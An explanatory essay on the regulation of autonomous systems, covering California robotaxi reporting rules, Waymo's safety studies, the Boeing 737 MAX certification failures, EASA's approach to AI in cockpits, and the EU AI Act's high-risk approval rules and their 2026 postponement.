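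The 2026 rules partly address this. The DMV can now suspend a deployment permit over misleading information in any submission, whereas the older rule covered only misrepresented safety information. Companies must also send the DMV their full federal crash reports, even if the federal government rescinds its own reporting order, but copies of Cruise's federal reports would have had the same omission. Companies must preserve at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before each collision, but Cruise's omission concerned what happened afterwards. The DMV can demand more information, including video, and can act on credible reports from the public and other agencies. Those outside reports matter most, since another agency alerted the DMV in 2023.

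### Why disengagement counts misled

California had long published a different safety measure. Each year, companies that tested with safety drivers had to report every "disengagement", meaning any time the driver took over or the system switched itself off because of a failure or a safety concern. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

The Chinese company Baidu ranked first in the 2019 figures with 18,050 miles per disengagement, ahead of Waymo with 13,219 and Cruise with 12,221. Few people in the industry thought Baidu had the best driving system. It had covered only 108,300 miles, while Waymo had driven more than thirteen times as far. Baidu's figure was based on just six disengagements, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles.

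Larger samples would not have made the ranking of companies reliable. Each company decided which takeovers counted. A team that tried new software on crowded streets would look worse than one that repeated an easy route, though it might be learning more. Cars without a safety driver had nobody to take over, so the measure left out the most advanced tests. A company that wanted a good figure also had a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening early. The danger of late intervention was clear after 2018, when a safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, failed to stop an Uber test car before it killed a pedestrian.

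The DMV dropped the count in 2026, saying it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies testing the cars must instead report their monthly mileage and three kinds of event. The first is a takeover in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the software from driving reliably. The second is a driverless car stopping in a live traffic lane and needing a person to move or retrieve it. The third is hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

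Hard braking and stranded cars are better measures because they depend less on the company's judgement. With system failures, there is still room to argue about what counts as a malfunction. The braking rule also applies only on roads with speed limits of at least 35 miles per hour, which excludes many of the city streets where robotaxis mostly operate.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven enough miles to compare its crash record directly with that of human drivers. A 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, a team from Waymo, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It compared the crashes in reports Waymo must file with NHTSA to police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same places and on the same types of road.

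Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers (95% interval 39% to 99%), and about 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The largest reduction was at junctions, where there were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles (87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers. Waymo later reported about 90% fewer serious crashes over a cumulative 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

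Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. In a study released in December 2024, Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. There were nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. Human drivers would be expected to have 78 and 26 over the same distance, based on Swiss Re's data from 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. If those expected numbers are treated as exact, the 95% confidence intervals for the reductions are 78% to 95% for property damage and 72% to 99% for bodily injury. Liability claims mostly track fault, so this study suggests that Waymo's cars rarely cause crashes. The study of police-reported crashes also counts those that other drivers caused.

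Waymo employees helped write both studies, and the company supplies the mileage used to calculate every rate. This is a weakness, but a smaller one than it sounds, because outsiders can recount the crashes from the public reports. A company that files a false report with NHTSA risks penalties like those Cruise faced. Injured people, their lawyers and the police could also expose an undercount.

The choice of human benchmark is harder to settle. The Waymo team raised the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of such crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, a reduction of 80% would shrink to about 71% (1 − 0.20/0.68), which is still large. Human averages also include drunk drivers and old cars. Swiss Re therefore also compared Waymo with recent car models that have modern driver assistance, and the reductions were still 86% for property damage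 and 90% for injury. Neither study compares Waymo with a sober, attentive professional driver, which is arguably the fairer test of a taxi.

A third objection is that Waymo drives on easier roads. It chose its cities, and public riders got no motorway trips during these studies. The team therefore left motorway crashes out of the human figures and weighted the rest towards the areas where Waymo drives. This accounts well for location, but it cannot fully account for the trips Waymo declines, such as those in bad weather. Robotaxis also travel empty between fares, when there are no occupants to injure. Whether an airbag goes off depends much less on who is on board, and crashes in which one did fell by about as much.

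The mileage is still too small to compare death rates. At the national rate, 56.7 million miles would bring 0.6 deaths, so a record with no deaths over that distance would prove little. Kalra and Paddock's formula also assumes no deaths, and that condition no longer holds. In January 2025 a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man in another vehicle died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the human death rate includes crashes like this one, so a fair comparison must count it. Estimating a rate from a few such events takes far more than 275 million miles.

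### School buses

Driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still repeat a specific error. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The Austin school district counted about 20 such violations during the school year. Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported more violations after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot issue fines, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. That month a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA began another investigation. Waymo said its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the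 impact.

No one had been hurt in the Austin cases when the recall was filed, so they would not appear in either Waymo study. The school district, which had no stake in Waymo's permits, found them by watching recordings from cameras on the buses.

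## Aircraft automation, pilot training and the Boeing 737 MAX

California lets a robotaxi company design both the training course and the assessment for its remote staff. Aviation regulators oversee operators more closely, and they approve the aircraft and its crew separately. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate once it finds that an aircraft's design meets the safety rules. A manufacturer that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended certificate, and the FAA then mainly reviews the changes.

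Airliner pilots need a type rating, a qualification to fly one type of aircraft, which they earn through classes, simulator sessions and a test with an examiner. All versions of the Boeing 737 share one rating, so a 737 pilot who moves to a newer version needs only "differences training". An FAA board decides whether that training requires simulator sessions or just a computer course.

The FAA also delegates much of the work of checking a design. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees, who are still paid by the company, to determine on the agency's behalf whether parts of the aircraft comply with the rules. In 2019 the agency's acting head told Congress that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. That is a good argument for delegating routine checks, but a weaker one for delegating judgements on which the product's sales depend.

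### A flight-control function that relied on one sensor

The 737 MAX received an amended certificate on 8 March 2017. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes it as the 12th derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines could push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was conventional software, not AI, because engineers wrote its rules and it did not learn. It is relevant here because it moved the aircraft's controls on its own, and when it went wrong the pilots had seconds to diagnose the problem and override it.

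MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail. It acted when a sensor on the fuselage showed a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The MAX has two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

The first version of MCAS also needed a second signal, a high g-force, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect. It dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. If a pilot countered the movement with the switch on the control column, MCAS paused for five seconds and could then act again, so one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. Boeing did not redo the whole safety analysis for the stronger version, and key FAA officials learned of the change only after the first crash.

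Aviation rules tie the allowed frequency of a failure to its worst effect. A "major" failure, which adds to the crew's workload, may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure is once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause one. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that last limit in flight would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 2,000 years for 400 aircraft each flying ten hours a day. Certification therefore relies on analysis and the assumptions behind it.

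Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, which made a single sensor acceptable. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, using an existing procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never gave the FAA this result. The National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that Boeing's tests left out the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off at the same time.

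In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who was authorised to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the question stayed within Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported potential "undue pressure".

### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

Boeing wanted the MAX to require only computer-based differences training. Simulator sessions cost airlines money and take pilots off the schedule, so an aircraft that doesn't require them is easier to sell. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines, its first American customer for the MAX, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. A new automatic function that pilots had to learn about could have led the FAA to require simulator sessions.

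On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing approved a stronger version of MCAS, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change. Later that year the FAA board provisionally accepted computer-based training. Pilots then began flying the MAX without knowing that MCAS existed.

They also lacked a warning that should have helped, an alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The alert was meant to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, postponed the fix to 2020 and did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

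### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight the plane's MCAS software repeatedly pushed the nose down, until a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain wrote the speed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log, but not that the crew had used the switches.

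The following morning a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

In November the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, without naming MCAS. The next month the agency estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX soon after takeoff. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

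The Ethiopian crew did use the two switches. But without electrical power they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand, and at that speed the force of the air on the stabiliser made the wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Some people put more of the blame on the pilots and airlines, with some justification. Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in their October 2019 final report, including a miscalibrated sensor, an incomplete maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency. American investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, neglected the crew's performance, including their leaving the engines near takeoff power. But three crews met this fault, and the only one that survived had an extra pilot to diagnose it. The safety analysis was wrong to assume that ordinary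 crews would respond within four seconds, whatever else the pilots did.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's central technical findings do not depend on it alone, because the Indonesian investigators also faulted the reliance on a single sensor, the assumption about pilots' reactions and the lack of information in the manuals. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If so, the rules were inadequate, as the committee concluded.

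In January 2021 Boeing admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022. As in the Cruise case, the regulator depended on the company for facts it could not learn any other way.

### What changed before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing also repaired the disagreement alert and rewrote the checklists. It dropped its opposition to simulator training in January 2020, and every pilot must now complete such training,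 including practice with a failed sensor, before flying the aircraft.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the aircraft's controls without a pilot's command, and they face penalties for hiding safety-critical information. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees' work can be penalised. The agency must also check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates a finding about a critical new design feature. This rule is aimed at the four-second assumption. The FAA still delegates certification work because Congress did not provide the staff to do it in-house.

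### Levels of AI in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects AI to take on more of a pilot's work over time and sorts systems by how much they do. EASA (2026) described four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators:

| Level | Division of work | Example function |
|---|---|---|
| 0: information automation | Software gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Removing noise from recorded flight data |
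| 1: assistance | A person decides and acts, using the AI's information or advice | Warning pilots that they may run off the end of the runway |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | The AI takes decisions or actions under human oversight | A virtual co-pilot that changes course while the pilot supervises |
| 3: advanced automation | The AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time | A cargo drone that chooses its own emergency landing site |

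The Level 1 example is a real product and the others are illustrations. If MCAS had been AI, it would have belonged in Level 2 at least, since it acted by itself under human oversight that existed on paper, with pilots supposed to be able to stop it. EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic when things go wrong.

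### Why a trained model needs a different kind of evidence

In conventional aviation software, every function begins as a written requirement, such as "warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up". Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Testers then check that their tests have run every line and every branch, because code that no test runs may be unnecessary or contain a fault. In this example, the tests must include cases where the warning is given and cases where it is not.

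This method breaks down for a neural network because nobody can trace one of its weights, the numbers that store what it learned, to one requirement. Measuring how much of the software the tests have run doesn't help either, because nearly every input passes through the whole network. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage, as *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* points out. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the engineers who wrote the paper, work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which would all like to get such systems approved.

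EASA's approach is "learning assurance", a set of planned steps that give enough confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The developer first defines the conditions in which the model will work and shows that the data cover them. For a runway alert, these would include short runways, wet surfaces and heavy aircraft. The developer then tests the model on data not used for training and shows that small changes in the input don't cause large errors. It must also quantify how much worse the model could perform on cases outside its training data. Finally, it shows that the model behaves the same way on the aircraft's small computer as on the powerful computers used for training. If the onboard computer changes later, the developer has to work out which of these steps to repeat.

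Performance on unseen cases is the hardest to quantify. Mathematical guarantees for large networks are often too loose to be useful, and EASA has funded research on practical methods. Small networks are much easier to check. Testing four inputs at 100 values each gives 100 million combinations, and a computer can try them all.

At first, EASA will accept only models that finish learning before they go into service, and none in components whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. This stages approval by severity, starting with the least dangerous functions. It works only if the manufacturer rates severity correctly, and Boeing's rating of MCAS in normal flight was wrong. Learning assurance alone would not have caught that mistake, because MCAS followed its specification and the specification was faulty.

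### First approvals and unfinished rules

Brazil's aviation regulator, ANAC, announced in December 2025 that it had approved a runway alert for an Embraer aircraft that uses small neural networks. ANAC used a special condition, a set of requirements for a feature that existing rules don't cover. The system warns pilots during landing if the aircraft may not stop in time, but it cannot control the aircraft. Embraer "froze" the networks after training, so they do not learn in flight.

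EASA then approved the runway alert on Embraer's E2 airliner, Donald (2026) reported in July (*Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer's E2 Airliner by EASA*). Donald does not mention neural networks, but this is very probably the same system. Brazil had certified it first, and Dubois had named runway alerts as the likely first AI application in Europe (*EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

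The FAA has worked project by project. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Collins deliberately chose a function whose failure would have minor effects, since the pilot can ignore the advice. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, so engineers can check its answers against the original. They cannot do that with a network that spots other aircraft through a camera, because no formula gives the right answer. One such system, PilotEye from the Swiss company Daedalean, was under joint review by the FAA and EASA in October 2025, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association.

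General rules are further behind. In November 2025 EASA proposed requirements for Levels 1 and 2, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, but the agency had not published its replies as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the requirements to particular areas of aviation. Level 3 has only a draft guidance paper, which EASA released in June.

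Manufacturers are also waiting for a joint technical standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, whose committee began work in 2019. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first issued in 2024, sets out a strategy, not requirements. It favours using existing rules wherever they work, starting with low-risk uses, and using models that do not change in service. It gives no dates. According to Weitering's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024), EASA's roadmap projects that AI will assist pilots this decade and that fully autonomous airliners will arrive around 2050.

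## The EU's approval rules for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies many kinds of software as high-risk, including systems that rank job applicants, score borrowers, mark exams or read medical scans. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must show that the system meets a common set of requirements. In most cases the company does the assessment itself.

No company has to meet these duties yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and a year later for AI in regulated products. Nine days before the first date, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

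### Which systems count

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first applies to AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to check that product. Many medical devices are in this group. Cars and aircraft are regulated separately, and the authorities for those sectors write matching requirements into their own rules, as EASA is doing for cockpit AI. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery into this separate group.

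An AI system can also count as high-risk if its use is on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The employment entry includes software that filters applications, evaluates candidates or helps decide on promotion and dismissal.

The Act's meaning of "high-risk" is narrower than the ordinary one. A general chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice can seriously harm someone, but the Act does not treat it as high-risk unless its maker intends it for a listed use or it counts as a medical device. Under the amended text (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), a system's intended purpose includes what the company claims in its sales material. A company therefore cannot market a tool to recruiters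 and escape the rules by writing "not for hiring" in the manual.

Listed systems are exempt if they pose no significant risk and do only a minor task. The task may be narrowly procedural, prepare for a later assessment, or improve work that a person has already finished. The exemption also covers software that looks for patterns or deviations in past human decisions without replacing them. According to the law firm Freshfields, turning unstructured text into structured data can qualify as a procedural task, so a program that only copies the dates from CVs into a table might be exempt. A program that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates them from their personal data, is never exempt.

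The company itself decides whether it qualifies. It must record its reasoning before sale and show it to the authorities on request.

### A hiring tool's route to market

Suppose a company makes software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for a supermarket chain. Ranking candidates is profiling, so the exemption does not apply. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

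The provider starts with risk management. Under Article 9 it must identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, reduce them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. The provider sets the thresholds itself. The Act does not specify, for example, how many good candidates a hiring tool may wrongly reject.

The data used to train and test the tool must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, but a test set with too few people from one group can hide them. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants overall but 20% of those over 60, and the test data include 50 qualified applicants over 60. A standard statistical test would miss the doubled error rate about 44% of the time, so a provider could test in good faith and still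 sell a tool that discriminates by age.

The provider then writes technical documentation, builds in automatic logging, and drafts instructions for the deployer that state how accurate the tool is. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person understand the tool's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the tool's ranking and stop the tool. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and handling complaints.

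The next step is the conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets all these requirements. For a hiring tool, the provider does this check itself, under a procedure called internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its quality system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and enters the tool in an EU database.

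After the sale, the provider must collect evidence on how the tool performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident, because the definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Such discrimination is hard to detect because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected, and the supermarket never sees how well they would have done the job. It therefore has little way to tell whether a rejection was correct, just as an eye clinic has little way to tell when a "not detected" screening result is wrong.

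A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Selling the ranking tool as a way to choose which employees to dismiss would require a new assessment, but monthly retraining would not if the tool was designed to keep learning and the provider had described the changes in its documentation. The FDA's change control plans are similar, but nobody outside the company has to read a hiring tool's plan.

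### Who does the checking

Some systems need an outside examiner, called a notified body. This is an organisation, often a commercial testing firm, that a national authority has designated to assess products under EU law. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the amendment divide the work as follows:

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, and all other listed uses except biometrics | The provider |
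| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, if those standards are missing, restricted or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Regulated products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

When police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

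Besides reading the provider's file, a notified body can ask for further tests or run its own. The European Commission's *Annex 7* requires the provider to declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. These rules limit repeated attempts, which could let a flawed system pass by luck, whereas a provider that assesses itself can run its test as often as it likes. Notified bodies' certificates also expire, after at most four years for listed uses and five for products, while a self-assessment lasts until the system is substantially modified.

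The main argument for self-assessment is that professional certifiers had little experience with software that judges people when the EU wrote the Act, so compulsory outside review would have created a queue at a few inexperienced firms. The provider also knows its own system best. It risks fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the high-risk rules, and authorities can demand the documentation at any time.

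Those penalties deter violations only if authorities check for them. In the Cruise and Boeing cases, regulators depended on facts that the companies held, and an authority with thousands of hiring tools on its market will review few providers' files. The FDA's holds on radiology AI applications also show how often experienced companies submit weak evidence. Radiology has biopsies and later scans to check results against, but hiring has no equivalent, so a provider's self-assessment is likely to be weaker there and harder to contradict.

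Outside assessment has failed too. In 2010, French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system after eight visits over a decade, all announced in advance. Companies also choose and pay the notified bodies that assess them. Outside checks are much more useful when the examiner tests the product itself than when it reviews only procedures.

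The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the CE mark. Buyers can use this to tell the two kinds of approval apart, but few job applicants will see the mark or know what a missing number means.

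### The employer's part

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a supermarket that uses a high-risk AI system to rank job applicants must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Requiring authority is sensible, because a junior recruiter who has to justify every departure from the ranking will rarely depart from it. The supermarket must also tell applicants that the system is being used on them. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell workers' representatives and affected staff.

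The Act does not specify how long the overseers' training must last, what it must cover or whether anyone must test them afterwards, so a supermarket could satisfy the wording with an hour of slides. By contrast, pilots must pass an examiner's test for each type of aircraft, and IDx had to show that operators could take usable photographs after its four-hour course. Experiments have examined whether even good training helps people notice an AI system's errors.

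Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it. A public hospital that buys an AI hiring tool has to do this, but a supermarket that buys the same tool does not.

### What the public register shows

On the register's front page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, the European Commission promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU". The register cannot provide this because private companies do not have to record which systems they use. An applicant could look up the ranking tool but could not learn from the register that the supermarket uses it. Only public bodies register their use, along with a summary of their fundamental rights assessment, according to the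 European Commission's *Article 49*. The site is still labelled "POC", the usual abbreviation for proof of concept.

For each listed system, the provider must enter its intended purpose, the data it uses, a short description of how it works, the countries where it is sold, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* contains no entry for test results or incidents. The instructions are probably the most useful item, because they must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. A researcher could collect these figures for every hiring tool in Europe, though they would be hard to compare if providers used different metrics.

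Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Even there, providers leave out information about the data the system uses and how it works, as well as its instructions. *Annex II*, by the European civil liberties monitoring group Statewatch, marks these omissions line by line. Secrecy is somewhat justified where a suspect could learn to evade a system. It is harder to justify for software that assesses asylum claims, since an error can seriously harm applicants, who have little ability to discover it. Critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally rather than in the EU database.

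### Testing on real applicants before sale

Under Article 60 of the Act, a provider can test a system on real people before its conformity assessment. The provider must submit a test plan to the national authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, except in some police tests, and may leave at any time. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

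That last condition affects how a hiring tool could be tested. If the tool rejects a candidate and the supermarket hires somebody else, the decision is hard to undo. The safest test would have recruiters decide without seeing the tool's ranking, then compare their decisions with it, as the IDx-DR trial did with its graders. But that test would not show how recruiters behave when they can see the ranking.

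The larger weakness is that such tests are voluntary. A provider may rely entirely on stored applications, as many American makers of medical AI rely on stored scans. The Act also does not widen permission in steps, so a tool that passes its assessment can go to every large employer in Europe the next day. Staged release is possible in regulatory sandboxes similar to Utah's, which every member state must now have running by 2 August 2027.

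The amendment extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices. It also lets countries set up their own schemes for cars, aircraft and machinery.

### Why the EU postponed the rules

The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and certifiers. Companies would have had to prove "appropriate" accuracy without an agreed way to measure it. This concern is fair, especially for small firms that cannot afford lawyers to interpret the requirement.

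The Commission first proposed that the duties apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, or on a final deadline if that came first. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Fixed dates make planning easier and remove an incentive for industry members of the standards committees to work slowly, but the rules could still begin before all the standards exist.

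Civil society groups objected from the start, calling the wider package of changes to EU digital law, of which this was one part, a rollback of digital rights. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the core protections. They also opposed the Commission's plans to drop registration for exempt systems and to end companies' duty on AI literacy. They argued that dropping registration would give providers more reason to claim exemptions they did not deserve.

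The final text is a compromise. Exempt systems still go into the register, but providers no longer have to summarise why the exemption applies or list the countries where the system is sold. A journalist can see that a company calls its tool "preparatory" but not why, though authorities can still demand the full reasoning. The EU described the change as reducing paperwork, but companies must still write down their reasoning, so publishing a short summary would have added very little work.

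The AI literacy rule previously required companies to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Companies must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This duty applies to all AI systems, and the stricter requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains. The old wording was vague enough that the change may weaken the rule only slightly in practice, but the new duty gives inspectors little to enforce because it sets no required level of understanding.

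A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the rules take effect can keep selling the same type and model without any assessment until it significantly changes the design. The original Act already exempted older systems, but the postponement gives companies 16 more months to bring listed systems to market on these terms. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without a conformity assessment. The exemption also gives providers a reason to put off improvements, including safety fixes that would require a significant redesign. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

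Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, a requirement the delay does not cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Standards and certifiers

Most of the Act's requirements are broad. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards that are supposed to turn these requirements into something an engineer can test. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

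CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the EU AI Act, on quality management systems. The Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider could follow it fully and still sell an inaccurate hiring tool. The risk management standard was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out to national members for comment.

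To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that win enough support at the comment stage. They will address comments from that stage only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Several members of the technical committee warned that the faster process could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, the law firm CMS reported. Their concern has some weight, because a standard with a flaw that a commenter has already spotted could carry a presumption of compliance until the revision comes out.

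Certifiers are also in short supply. The amendment lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices check the AI requirements too, if they have shown certain competences. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment's preamble describes the power to check AI requirements as lasting 18 months. If so, it will expire about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so the bodies will need their new designations by the time those duties start. Each body must state which kinds of AI it can assess, from image analysis to generative systems, which should prevent one that knows only X-ray software from certifying a chatbot.

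### What a CE mark has meant for medical AI

Since the high-risk duties have not started, nobody can yet measure whether they make systems safer. The nearest evidence comes from radiology software, which has carried CE marks for years under medical device law. Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of 100 such products on sale in 2020 and published the results in *European Radiology* in 2021. They found none for 64 of them. A follow-up by Antonissen and colleagues, in the same journal, looked at the 173 products on the market in 2023:

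| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| CE-marked radiology AI products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence of effects on decisions, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 237 | 639 |
| Share of papers independent of the manufacturer | 49% | 45% |
| Share of papers that were prospective | 19% | 16% |

This is a large improvement, but the cause is unclear. Stricter EU rules for medical devices took effect in 2021, and many products that had no studies in 2020 also had three more years to acquire some. There is no sign that the quality of the studies improved, and the falls in the last two rows are small enough to be chance. About 59 products were still on sale in 2023 without any peer-reviewed studies.

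As with the FDA's public summaries, a missing paper does not prove that a product is untested, because a notified body may have seen unpublished results. An employer choosing a hiring tool will often be in a weaker position than a hospital, because no notified body will have seen the tool's results and the AI Act does not require the provider to publish a study.

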